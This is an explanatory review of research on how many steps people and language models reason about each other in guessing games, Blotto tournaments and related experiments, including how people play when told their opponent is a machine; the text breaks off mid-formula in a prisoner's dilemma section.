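# When an AI models people more deeply than people can model it

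## How many steps people reason about each other

Game theory is the study of situations in which what a person gets depends on other people's choices as well as her own, such as bidding in an auction or setting a price against a rival shop. To choose well, she has to form some idea of what the others will do, while they form ideas about her. Since the early 1990s, economists and psychologists have measured how many steps of "I think that you think" people take, and have usually found one or two. A program can compute many more steps, and it can also learn from records of human play what people tend to choose. Whether the side using the program gains from this, and at whose expense, depends first on how people actually reason about each other.

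### The guessing game and two models of it

The standard way to measure how many steps people reason about each other is a guessing game. Everyone in a group simultaneously picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. A player who treats the others' numbers as random expects them to average 50, so she should guess two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. (Her own guess also affects the average, which lowers the exact answer to 32.6 in a group of fifteen, but researchers usually ignore this.) This is her best response, the choice that pays most given what she expects the others to do. But if the others reason the same way, they will all guess 33.3, and she does better with 22.2. Repeating the reasoning gives 14.8, then 9.9, and the guesses keep shrinking toward 0. Nobody has a reason to change their guess only when everybody picks 0, so this is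 the game's one Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others.

To reason all the way to 0, a player must be clever and must also believe that the others are rational, that they believe everyone else is rational, and so on without end.

Level-k models cut this chain off after a finite number of steps. They go back to Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) and to experiments that Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson ran at about the same time. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about anyone else, which in the guessing game means picking at random. A player at each higher level best-responds to players one level below. In the two-thirds game, a level-k player therefore guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, where k is the player's reasoning depth.

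The model has an odd feature. A level-5 player believes that everybody else is exactly level 4, so deeper players hold beliefs that are further from the truth. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, repaired this by changing what players believe. In a cognitive hierarchy each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, in their correct relative proportions. Her only mistake is to overlook people who think as far as she does or further. The shares of the levels follow a Poisson distribution:

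f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

Here f(k) is the share of players who take k steps, and τ (tau) is the average number of steps. τ alone determines the share of players at every level. As k rises, each level becomes rarer relative to the one below it, which fits the idea that each further step puts more strain on working memory.

With an average depth of 1.5, the value that Camerer and colleagues suggest for predicting play in new games, the formula puts 22 percent of players at level 0, 33 percent at level 1, 25 percent at level 2, 13 percent at level 3 and the remaining 7 percent higher up. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 or 1. She rescales those two shares to add up to one, which gives 0.4 and 0.6, and expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40. She therefore guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7, compared with 22.2 for a level-2 player in the plain level-k model. Level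 3 guesses 23.9, level 4 guesses 22.8, and the guesses at higher levels settle near 22.3 instead of falling to 0. Past a certain depth, further thinking changes neither the player's belief nor her choice, so it doesn't raise her payoff.

### What the experiments found

Nagel seated students in groups of 15 to 18 and paid the winner of each round 20 German marks, about $13. The two-thirds version had 67 players, the one-half version had 48, and the four-thirds version had 51. In the first round of the two-thirds game, the average guess was 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses in the one-half and two-thirds versions were close to the one-step or two-step number. Only 6 to 10 percent reached three steps or more. The clusters moved when the multiplier changed, which is good evidence that many players were reasoning from 50 rather than just picking a low number. The most profitable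 guess in the two-thirds game was about 25, so players who took two steps did nearly as well as possible.

Each group played four rounds, and the guesses fell quickly. By the last round, the median guess in the two-thirds sessions was between 3 and 10. Nagel's analysis suggests that players were adjusting to each round's lower average rather than learning to think more steps ahead. When she measured steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth stayed at two.

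A single guess is weak evidence of how someone reasons. A guess of 22 may come from two steps of level-k reasoning, or equally from ruling out every number above 66.7, assuming that the others choose at random from what is left, and best-responding to that. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, addressed this ambiguity by giving each of 88 subjects 16 different games without feedback. Each player had her own lower limit, upper limit and target, and earned more the closer her guess was to her target times her partner's guess. The levels imply very different guesses in these games, so a subject's 16 guesses together can help identify how she reasons.

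Of the 88 subjects, 43 made guesses that almost exactly matched one type's in at least seven games. Twenty of them were level 1, twelve were level 2, three were level 3, and eight played the equilibrium. Costa-Gomes and Crawford then fitted types to all the subjects, using both their guesses and a record of which payoff figures each had looked up. After a strict check on the fit, they classified 29 subjects as level 1, 14 as level 2, one as level 3 and ten as equilibrium, and left 33 unclassified. They also searched for a type they called Sophisticated, a person who best-responds to what the other subjects actually do, and found one subject who passed the check.

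The 11–20 game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012, makes the steps easier to see. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. A player who ignores the other asks for 20, and each shekel below that is one more step of undercutting. Of 108 students, about three quarters asked for 19, 18 or 17, which is one to three steps. Few asked for 15 or 16, though in equilibrium players would choose one of those amounts half of the time.

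Terri Kneeland's 2015 ring games avoid any assumption about level 0. Four players form a chain. The last has one choice that is best whatever the others do, and each of the others needs to predict the next player's choice. Each subject played every position, and the first tested whether they could reason through all four links. Kneeland found that 93 percent of subjects were rational in the basic sense and 71 percent also relied on the next player being rational. The share fell to 44 percent at the third link and 22 percent at the fourth. Subjects reasoned somewhat more deeply than in the guessing games, perhaps because the payoff tables set out the chain in order.

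The subject pool makes a large difference too. Camerer and colleagues estimated the average number of steps in 24 sets of guessing-game data and got a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. Sixty estimates from other kinds of game had a median of 1.55. Some of the pools that played the standard two-thirds game differed widely:

| Who played | Number of people | Average guess | Estimated average steps |
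|---|---|---|---|
| Company chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| Eighty-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Newspaper readers who chose to enter | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

People may also reason through more steps when more money is at stake. In a related game, the estimated number of steps at least doubled when the stakes rose from $1 to $4, although only 14 people played for $4. "One or two steps" is a fair description of ordinary volunteers playing a game for the first time, but not of trained people.

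### Ability or belief

All these figures are lower bounds on how many steps people can reason. A player who understood the whole argument for guessing 0 should still have guessed about 25 among Nagel's students, because most of them would not follow it. Her guess would then have looked like only two steps of reasoning. A low measured depth can therefore reflect either the player's own limit or her belief, often correct, about the other players' limits.

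The number of steps people take clearly depends in part on their beliefs about their opponents. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2024) describes two experiments that varied the opponent. In 2012, Marina Agranov and colleagues had subjects face one another, economics graduate students, or players who chose at random. In 2016, Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta told subjects whether their opponents studied humanities or mathematics and science, or whether they had scored high or low on a test. In both experiments, subjects' choices responded to this information. A person who takes more steps against a stronger opponent must have been able to take more than they did against the weaker one. Costa-Gomes and Crawford similarly attributed the departures from equilibrium in their own results to mistaken beliefs about others, because their 35 clearest level-k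 subjects had followed an exacting rule with great precision, which does not look like confusion.

People's reasoning ability also limits how many steps they take. In a study that Chen and colleagues cite, each subject played both sides of a two-person guessing game and collected both payoffs. Beliefs about another player could no longer matter, but 69 percent of the subjects still missed the equilibrium.

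Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two causes for each person. They had 293 students in Taiwan play ring games and guessing games, both against computer players and against choices that other students had made earlier. The instructions described the computers as fully rational and as expecting rationality from others, so students had no reason to stop early out of doubt that their opponent would follow the argument. In the guessing games, some students reasoned further against the computers, and the share at the highest measured level rose from 16 percent to 30 percent. Overall, though, about 70 percent stayed below the third level even against the computers.

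That last figure probably understates the students' ability a little, because the researchers scored each student by the lower of her results in the two kinds of game. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the description of the computers may also have taught some students how to reason and confused others. Still, beliefs alone can't easily explain a result this large. Most people seem to have a real limit on how many steps they can reason, and it is not far above what they show in ordinary play.

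### Does depth belong to the person?

How deeply a person reasons in one game does not always predict how deeply she will reason in another. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested this with four undercutting games, presented as payoff tables, and six two-person guessing games. Subjects' depth was moderately consistent across the undercutting games. It was not consistent at all across the guessing games, where even the ranking of subjects by depth did not hold. Quizzes meant to measure strategic or general intelligence mostly failed to predict a subject's depth.

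One result from Georganas and colleagues is particularly hard to explain with the level-k account. They changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that it had a dominant strategy, a choice at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. Players who were computing best responses should have noticed it, but very few people chose it, and overall behaviour hardly changed. Georganas and colleagues suspect that people have several rules of thumb, and that level-k reasoning is only one of them. They think the long instructions and comprehension test in the Costa-Gomes and Crawford experiment may have prompted people to use it.

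Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, that people's levels vary because their beliefs about their opponents vary. When playing against computers, 38 percent of their students showed the same level in both kinds of game, only about 6 percentage points more than expected if the two levels were unrelated. A stable trait may well exist, but this evidence suggests it is weak, so a forecast of one person's play in an unfamiliar game should carry a wide margin of error.

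Some evidence suggests that people can reason more deeply when the game is simple enough. Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012), in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, analysed games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so players had no reason to think about fairness or returning favours. Behaviour was consistent with three levels of reasoning, whereas an earlier view held that people generally stop at one. The result is not directly comparable with Nagel's first round, because these players had repeated trials to learn about an opponent they believed was human. They learned slowly, and in the best-fitting models they gave new evidence about the opponent well under half the weight that correct updating would give it.

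### When only one side has the model

In one-sided modeling, one player has an accurate predictive model of the other, who has none in return. A machine might be ahead of a person because it takes more steps of reasoning about the other player, has a better statistical model of people in general, or has more data on this particular person. These advantages are easy to confuse, and they are not equally useful.

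Extra steps of reasoning help little on their own. A program that ran the level-k calculation for ten steps would guess 0.9 in the two-thirds game and lose to an ordinary student who guessed 25. A program given only the average guess of such groups, about 37, would guess 24.5 without any chain of reasoning and would have done very well in Nagel's classroom. Costa-Gomes and Crawford looked for subjects who could predict a population correctly, a type they called Sophisticated, and found only one.

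Data on one person can help a machine more than population shares alone. Take a two-person game with limits and targets like those they used. The person may guess from 100 to 500 and aims for 0.7 times the machine's guess, while the machine may guess from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times hers. In equilibrium she guesses 210 and the machine guesses 300. A level-1 person expects the machine to guess the middle of its range, 600, so she guesses 420, and the machine's best response is 546. A level-2 person expects the machine to assume she will guess the middle of her own range, 300, and so to guess 390. She therefore guesses 273, and the machine's best response is 355. A machine that knows only the population shares has to compromise between these responses. One that has seen her play several similar games may not have to, provided that her level holds steady, which Georganas and colleagues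 doubt.

In this game the level-1 person is better off when the machine predicts her. Her guess of 420 misses her goal by 38 if the machine answers with 546, but would miss it by 210 if the machine kept to its equilibrium guess of 300. Exploitation is narrower than accurate prediction. It means using a regularity in the opponent's behaviour to earn more than the equilibrium payoff in a way that leaves the opponent worse off, which requires the two players' interests to conflict.

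## Language models in guessing games

Whether extra steps of reasoning help depends on how the other players reason. Suppose a large group plays the two-thirds guessing game exactly as the cognitive hierarchy model predicts, with an average depth of 1.5 steps. The average guess, weighted by the share of players at each level, is 33.5, so the winning number is two-thirds of that, or 22.3.

A player who reasons all the way to 0 misses by 22.3 and does worse than everyone who guessed below 44.7, about 88 percent of the group. A player who follows the plain level-k chain is almost exactly right after two steps, but after four she is further from the winning number than someone who took one step. Choosing 0 beats choosing 22.3 only if more than half of the group also chooses 0.

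When the game has only two players, the average is the midpoint between their guesses. The target, two-thirds of that average, is below the midpoint, so the lower guess always wins. Guessing zero is therefore a dominant strategy, and a player who sees this does not need to model the opponent.

Researchers have asked language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, to play both versions. The results show how deeply the models reason, or appear to reason, and whether they would have won.

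### What the models guess against people

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 guessing games that people had played in earlier experiments. The prompt gave the rules, the number of players and a short description of the opponents, and asked for a whole number with an explanation. The researchers collected 50 separate answers from each model for each game.

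Two of the games copied Nagel's. Her students averaged 36.7 in the two-thirds version and 27.1 in the one-half version, so the winning numbers were about 24.5 and 13.5.

| Model | Average guess, two-thirds game (24.5 wins) | Average guess, one-half game (13.5 wins) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 9.2 |
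| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Every model guessed lower than the students did. A good player should guess below the average, so this alone is not a mistake. The two GPT models came close to the winning number in the two-thirds game, and Claude came close in the one-half game. No model was close in both games, and Llama was far off in both. The GPT models barely changed their guesses when the multiplier changed, although two steps of reasoning lead to 22.2 in the two-thirds game and 12.5 in the one-half game.

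Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that language models see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. The Gemini and Llama results fit this conclusion well. But the prompt told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that took this literally would expect its opponents to follow each step of its own reasoning, which leads to a guess of 0. Some of the overestimation may therefore come from the prompt.

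The models did adjust their guesses to their opponents. In one pair of two-thirds games, the opponents had scored either high or low on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a measure of how well people resist a tempting first answer. Gemini guessed 0.4 against the high scorers and 24.9 against the low scorers, while Claude guessed 8.5 and 27.9. People with high scores do choose lower numbers, but Gemini's guess of 0.4 makes sense only if nearly all of them play the equilibrium. Even real audiences at game theory conferences averaged 19.0, which made 12.7 the winning number. Against that audience, Gemini guessed 7.4, Llama guessed 0.7, and GPT-4o guessed 20.5, which was higher than the game theorists' average.

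Small changes in wording also affected the models' guesses. When Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess in Nagel's two-thirds game rose from 22.2 to 33.5, a difference of one full step of reasoning, and Gemini's fell from 14.9 to 7.5. Because reasoning depth varied this much with phrasing, it is hard to treat it as a fixed property of the model.

Telling a model plainly that it faces a human seems to correct much of the overestimate. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. They first told each model how deeply its opponent reasoned and asked for the best response. Most models could answer correctly even when the opponent reasoned quite deeply, and many of their errors in the guessing game were arithmetic mistakes.

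When the models could choose how many levels deep to reason, they usually stopped at level 3 or 4. Against a human opponent, five of the eight models (o3, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking) most often played level 2. Claude 3.7 without extended thinking and Qwen 3 played level 3, and DeepSeek V3 played level 4. All eight went directly to the equilibrium against a copy of themselves. The written reasoning also shows that some models worked through further levels before settling on a lower one. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking took more steps than its answer needed in 37 percent of runs, and o3 did so in 21 percent.

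Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli take this as evidence that the models hold beliefs, learned from text, about how people behave. Level 2 would be an excellent choice against a large group of students. However, the researchers describe their games as having two players, and in a two-player guessing game no belief about people could make 22 a better choice than 0. If the models were told that they had a single opponent, they stopped at level 2 in a game where doing so could only hurt them.

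The same mistake appears in Alekseenko and colleagues' two-player games. GPT-4o mini explained one guess by starting from 50, taking two-thirds to get 33, and going a little lower to 22. This reasoning is sensible in a crowd but mistaken against one person. Against first-year students, the five models' average guesses ranged from 19 to 26. People make this mistake too. In the original experiment, only about one in ten students chose 0, and only 37 percent of professionals at decision-making conferences did.

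### Depth changes with the game

People's depth of reasoning in one game is a poor guide to their depth in another, and the same is true of language models. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) compared three standard models with three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Each model played each game 100 times. The table gives the average number of steps of strategic reasoning that best fits the answers under the cognitive hierarchy.

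| Player | Two-thirds game, 11 players | Four-thirds game | Two-person games with limits and targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (standard) | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

The estimated reasoning depth of 0 for people in the two-thirds game comes from Nagel's students, many of whom clearly reasoned a step or two, and its margin of error reaches 1.09. The estimates are therefore better for comparing players than for measuring any one of them. Even so, the reasoning models seem to reason much more deeply than people in the most famous version of the game. Against Nagel's students, o1-preview would probably have guessed too low to win, because two steps of reasoning worked best against them.

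The advantage shrinks in other games. In the four-thirds game, the chain of reasoning runs upwards, from 50 to 66.7 to 88.9 to 100, and takes fewer steps to finish, yet almost every model played as if it were choosing at random. Kader and Lee suggest that the models have mostly seen versions in which the numbers go down. In the two-person games that Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed, o1-preview was still ahead of the human subjects, but their margins of error overlap. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not play these games because they almost always failed the practice questions about best responses.

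In the 11–20 game, people reasoned more deeply than most of the models. Kader and Lee estimated that the human players reasoned just over three steps on average, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking showed comparable depth. o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 often asked for the safe 20 or seemed to choose at random. The game has no single best choice in equilibrium, so players have to vary what they ask for. However, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that when they asked a model repeatedly, it usually gave the same one or two amounts, even after they raised the setting that makes its output more random. An opponent who knew the amount could ask for one shekel less and collect the bonus.

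Poor results in less familiar games suggest that the models partly recall the published analysis of the two-thirds game. But recall can't explain everything. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli also built a new game, a table of payoffs with six options for each player and no story, and most of their models could still find the best response given the opponent's depth of reasoning. These models have more trouble predicting what an opponent will do than working out a response to a known opponent.

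*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives a more sceptical account. Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models and argues that each model retrieves a fixed level that its training has tied to a type of game. Guesses in the two-thirds game mostly fell as the models grew to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest model, with 32 billion, broke the pattern by guessing 44.4 at every randomness setting, which is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100. The 3-billion model guessed 0.9 or 44.5 depending on how strongly Teo had compressed it.

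The main evidence that the levels are static comes from a repeated game in which players pay into a common pot. People paid in less as the rounds passed, while the models' payments stayed flat or rose. The result comes from a working draft about one fairly old model family, so it provides little evidence about current systems. Alekseenko and colleagues saw a similar effect of size in the Llama family, where the average guess in Nagel's two-thirds game fell from 53 at 1 billion parameters to 17.7 at 405 billion, which is below the winning number of 24.5.

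Test results differ on whether language models reason more deeply than people. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) placed the models it tested between level 0 and level 1, below human players in earlier experiments. Differences between models and prompts probably explain much of the disagreement.

Tests of 2026 models show no clear link between general ability and winning. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models play the two-thirds game against recorded guesses from MobLab, a platform for economics experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, won most often, each in 17 percent of sessions. Claude Opus 5 won 16 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 percent. GPT-5.4 won 8 percent, slightly less than the 9 percent won by Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model.

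Whether a 17 percent win rate is good depends on the size of the groups. An average player would win about that often in a group of six, but the same rate would be impressive in a group of twenty. The comparison between models is easier to interpret, and it shows no sign that the strongest reasoners win more.

### The Blotto tournaments

Blotto games test a similar skill with far more possible choices. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which two candidates each divide up to 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. No single plan is best, because any plan loses to some other plan.

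The levels here start from an equal split of about 11 trips per state. A level-1 player gives up one state and spreads its trips over the other eight, which beats an equal split eight states to one. Each further level gives up one more state, so a level-4 player has five strong states and four weak ones. Giving up a fifth state would leave only four strong ones, too few to win the match on their own.

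Dagaev and colleagues ran three tournaments with plans submitted in late 2025. The first had 205 plans from human volunteers. The second had 207 human plans and one from each of several language models, and the third had 207 human plans and 207 from language models. Every plan played every other plan once. People took the top ten places in all three tournaments.

Among the human plans, level 4 earned between 34 and 44 more points than level 0, depending on the tournament. Levels 1 to 3 had no statistically clear advantage over level 0, and going beyond level 4 brought a weak gain in the first tournament and none in the other two. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that depth helps only when a player reaches the necessary level. There is little evidence about the lowest levels, since only about three human plans in each tournament were level 1. The levels also describe the shape of a plan, not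 the thinking behind it, since a player can arrive at five strong states just by noticing that five out of nine is a majority.

The average number of states won per match can make an intermediate level look better than it is, because a match won by eight states to one counts for no more than a match won by five to four. In the third tournament, the few human plans at level 1 won an average of 5.6 states per match, compared with 4.9 for level 4. Level-1 plans can beat equal splits by wide margins and still lose narrowly to level 4.

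The best plans also put a few trips into their weak states. The winner of the first tournament made between 13 and 21 trips to each of five states and between three and five to each of the rest. Those small numbers win states that opponents have nearly abandoned. The language models left many states that could be won this way. In the third tournament, 27 percent of their plans were at level 0, compared with 7 percent of the human plans, and 85 percent of the numbers they chose ended in 0, 1 or 2.

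Scores varied widely between models. Judging from the published scores, the average human plan earned about 238 points in the third tournament and the average model plan about 175. But Gemini 2.5 Pro (294), Grok 4 (291), GPT-5 (277) and o3 (268) all averaged more than the human plans, although none of the four had a plan in the top ten, which required at least 340 points. Much of the human lead over the models as a group is due to the weaker models, some of which averaged under 100.

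Dagaev and colleagues attribute the people's success to rules of thumb that suited the game and were varied enough to be hard to predict. The people did not win by predicting their opponents in detail. They hardly changed their plans when language models joined, and several plans did well in more than one tournament.

### Models that predict people

Winning a guessing game requires a good forecast of the group, and general-purpose language models are not always the best source of one. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025), by Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, compared two Anthropic models with 298 people who had played the two-player game. The smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, came closest to the average human depth, within 0.02 of a level, when it was given a detailed biography and had to predict the opponent's choice before making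 its own. The more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed by between one and almost three levels, depending on the setup.

Models also match the average of people's guesses more easily than the spread. In Teo's tests, each model gave one or two answers over and over, while people's guesses ranged widely. Making the output more random only widened the cluster around a single guess. Mixing models with different settings came closer to the human spread, because people differ in how they reason, not just in random error.

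Some researchers train models directly on records of human behaviour. The best-known is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues built by further training a language model on data from psychology experiments. Huang and colleagues tested it alongside general models on economic games from MobLab. One task was to reproduce the whole spread of first-round choices. The score is the average distance the predicted choices would have to move to match the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

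Centaur scored 16.9, compared with 24.2 for Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size, and 26.7 for Claude Opus 5. The best (lowest) score was 16.3, from a small model trained on social-science survey data. A fresh sample of real people would score about 2, so all of these forecasts are still rough.

Forecasts for one person are much worse. Given someone's choices in other games, the best model missed her first choice in a new game by 24.8 points on average. Always answering 50 would miss by 25 if people's choices were spread evenly from 0 to 100. They are not, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that play in other games reveals little about a person's first move. Centaur missed by 29.3, more than Llama's 26.4, so its advantage in forecasting groups did not carry over to individuals. When the models could see a person's earlier rounds in the same game, the average miss fell to 17.7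 for Claude Opus 5 and 23.3 for Centaur.

Further training seems to widen this gap between groups and individuals. Huang and colleagues trained two general models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour from games, surveys and research papers. Forecasts of groups improved by 46 to 63 percent, but forecasts of individuals improved by only 4 to 12 percent. The group forecast may be enough for a machine facing a crowd, such as a bidder in a large auction, but a machine facing one stranger gains much less from the training.

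A better forecast also helps a player only if the player acts on it. Centaur won only 4 percent of its guessing-game sessions, fewer than most of the general models. It was trained to choose as people do, and even a perfect imitator would win no more often than an average member of the group. To win, a program would have to forecast the group's average and guess two-thirds of it.

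## What people do when told the opponent is a machine

In most of these tests, language models played against choices that people had already made, so no person had to decide how to play against a machine. People who face that decision often play differently than they would against another person, for at least three possible reasons. They may expect the machine to reason more or less deeply than a person would. They may care less about what it earns, since no one takes home its winnings. They may also be more or less willing to punish it for treating them badly.

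A guessing game isolates the first reason fairly well, because the prize is fixed and the game ends before anyone can retaliate.

### Guessing against ChatGPT and Claude

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three for a £3 prize, shared if there was a tie. Each student played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The instructions were otherwise the same, and nobody learned any results until the end.

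The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by an average of 18 points, while about 38 percent guessed higher, by an average of 7. Three students (4 percent) chose 0 against students, and eleven (15 percent) did against the models. Without the zeros, the averages were 30.5 and 27.2, so the zeros account for nearly half of the gap.

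The order of the games weakens this result. Every student played against the models last, and some may have understood the game better by then. In three of the four sessions, the version against students came fourth or fifth in a series of six games, so those students had already had some practice. In these sessions alone, the gap between the averages shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. Choices of 0 still rose from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

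Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute the change mainly to strong reasoners, the 12 students (16.7 percent) who passed three checks. These students chose 0 in at least one of two games with two players, where 0 is a dominant strategy. They also found the winning number when they could see their opponents' choices, and their own guesses fit their predictions about other students.

These students were more likely than the others to choose 0 against the models, but the paper's counts conflict. One figure implies that they made four of the eleven zero choices, while the breakdown of students' explanations implies six. Either way, around half of the students who chose 0 were not in this group.

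Six of the eleven students who chose 0 said they did so because the models could reason their way to it. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize, and one expected the models to cooperate at least with each other. Cooperation is odd to expect here because three players who all choose 25 also get £1 each, and no agreement can make the prize larger. But 0 is the only number all three could agree on without giving anyone a reason to undercut the others, so these students had understood part of the game's logic.

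### Why the mistake cost nothing

Both models guessed 50. Barak and Costa-Gomes had put the game to GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in February 2024, describing the opponents only as two anonymous players. ChatGPT explained that 50 was in the middle of the range, which is roughly how a level-0 player would choose. The students who expected deep reasoning were wrong about these models, but they won anyway. If a student guesses x and both models guess 50, the target is

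T = 2/3 × (50 + 50 + x)/3 = (200 + 2x)/9

If a student guesses 0, the target is 22.2, so the student misses by 22.2 and the models miss by 27.8. Every other guess below 50 also wins outright, so a student who guessed 0 because they expected perfect reasoning earned as much as one who guessed 33 because they expected random numbers.

When two opponents make the same guess above 0, whether or not it is 50, any lower guess beats them both. Overestimating the machines can make a player lose when the machines' guesses differ. If the lower guess is a and the higher guess is b, a player who chooses 0 faces a target of 2(a + b)/9. She wins only if 0 is closer to that target than a is, which requires b to be less than 1.25 times a.

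Newer models could easily fail to meet that condition. In Nagel's version of the game, Alekseenko and colleagues recorded average guesses of about 16 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 22 for GPT-4o. A student playing against both of those guesses would lose narrowly to Claude by choosing 0, but would win with any whole number from 2 to 15.

Students can also lose by underestimating the machines. Their average guess of 23 would lose to the same pair. If both models chose 0, every higher guess would lose, and a student's best result would be a third of the prize, won by also choosing 0. More recent systems could realistically play this way, since all eight models that Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested went straight to the equilibrium when they faced copies of themselves. The belief that was wrong about GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which are now obsolete, may be closer to the truth for current models.

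### When the opponent may reason further than you

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models do not allow for a player who suspects that her opponent thinks further ahead than she does, as many people might when facing a machine. *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2022) describes an experiment designed to detect reasoning that these models leave out, though its participants played against people rather than machines.

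The experiment compares two games. In the first, the opponent has a dominant strategy. A participant who trusts the opponent to choose it can collect exactly 12 Canadian dollars without needing a theory of how the opponent thinks.

In the second game, each side has four options and none is dominant. One of the participant's options pays her $12, $13 or $11 against three of the opponent's choices and nothing against the fourth. If she thinks in levels, starting from an opponent who looks only at their own payoffs, she will expect one of the two choices against which this option pays $12 or $13. If she is sure it will be the $12 one, she can switch to another option and earn $14. Someone who reasons this way should value the second game at more than $12 and prefer it to the first.

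A participant who knows only that her opponent is rational cannot rule out that the opponent will make the choice that leaves her with nothing, because each of the opponent's four options is a best response to something she might do. If she thinks all four are equally likely, her own best option pays $9 on average, so she should prefer the first game, where the opponent's choice is obvious.

Halevy and colleagues had 235 students choose their moves in both games and then put a money value on playing each one. The main analysis used 343 choices by participants who had responded correctly to the dominant strategy. In 55 percent of these, the participant valued the first game at least as highly as the second, which the level models cannot explain. The share rose to 64 percent among participants whose valuations suggested they were nearly certain the opponent was rational. Two further games tested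 whether people simply liked smaller or simpler games, and the share stayed close to half after the researchers adjusted for that preference.

Participants made separate choices for an undergraduate opponent and for an economics PhD student with relevant training. They did not stop thinking in levels more often against the PhD student, which is evidence against the idea that people stop because they feel outmatched. Among 144 participants whose choices could be compared, 72 percent fitted the level models against both opponents or against neither, 12.5 percent fitted them only against the undergraduate, and 16 percent only against the PhD student.

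Many participants therefore seem to have had trouble predicting any opponent, not just cleverer ones. If the same is true when the opponent is a machine, telling people that they face a powerful model may change little, because they had no clear picture of their opponent's thinking to begin with. They may still do well in games where the opponent's incentives make its choice obvious.

### When people know the machine's strategy

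Many experiments tell people both that their opponent is a program and how it will play. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 experiments with computer players and found that people generally act more selfishly and more rationally against computers than against other people. Few of the experiments were designed to study the effect of a machine opponent. Most used programs to control what participants faced, so it is often hard to separate the effect of being told the opponent is a machine from the effect of knowing its strategy.

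Some of the results clearly come from changed beliefs. One experiment placed a single person in an asset market with programs that she knew would follow the equilibrium strategy. Mispricing was half as large as in all-human markets, probably because she didn't have to wonder whether other traders would push the price up.

Changed beliefs about an opponent can also make people more cooperative. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. In 1993, James Andreoni and John Miller varied the chance that a person's partner in a repeated version was a program playing tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. People cooperated more when this chance was 50 percent than when no programs took part. Even a selfish player has reason to cooperate with a partner who will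 cooperate in return.

People don't always make good use of what they know about a machine. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had 100 students play 24 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a program that used the Grim trigger strategy. The program cooperated until the student defected, then defected for the rest of that game. The students knew this, and in every round the screen showed them what the program would do next.

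Mutual cooperation paid a student 75 points per round, defecting against a cooperator paid 120, and mutual defection paid 30. After each round, the game continued with a known probability δ (delta). The expected totals were therefore:

- Always cooperating: 75 + 75δ + 75δ² + … = 75/(1 − δ)
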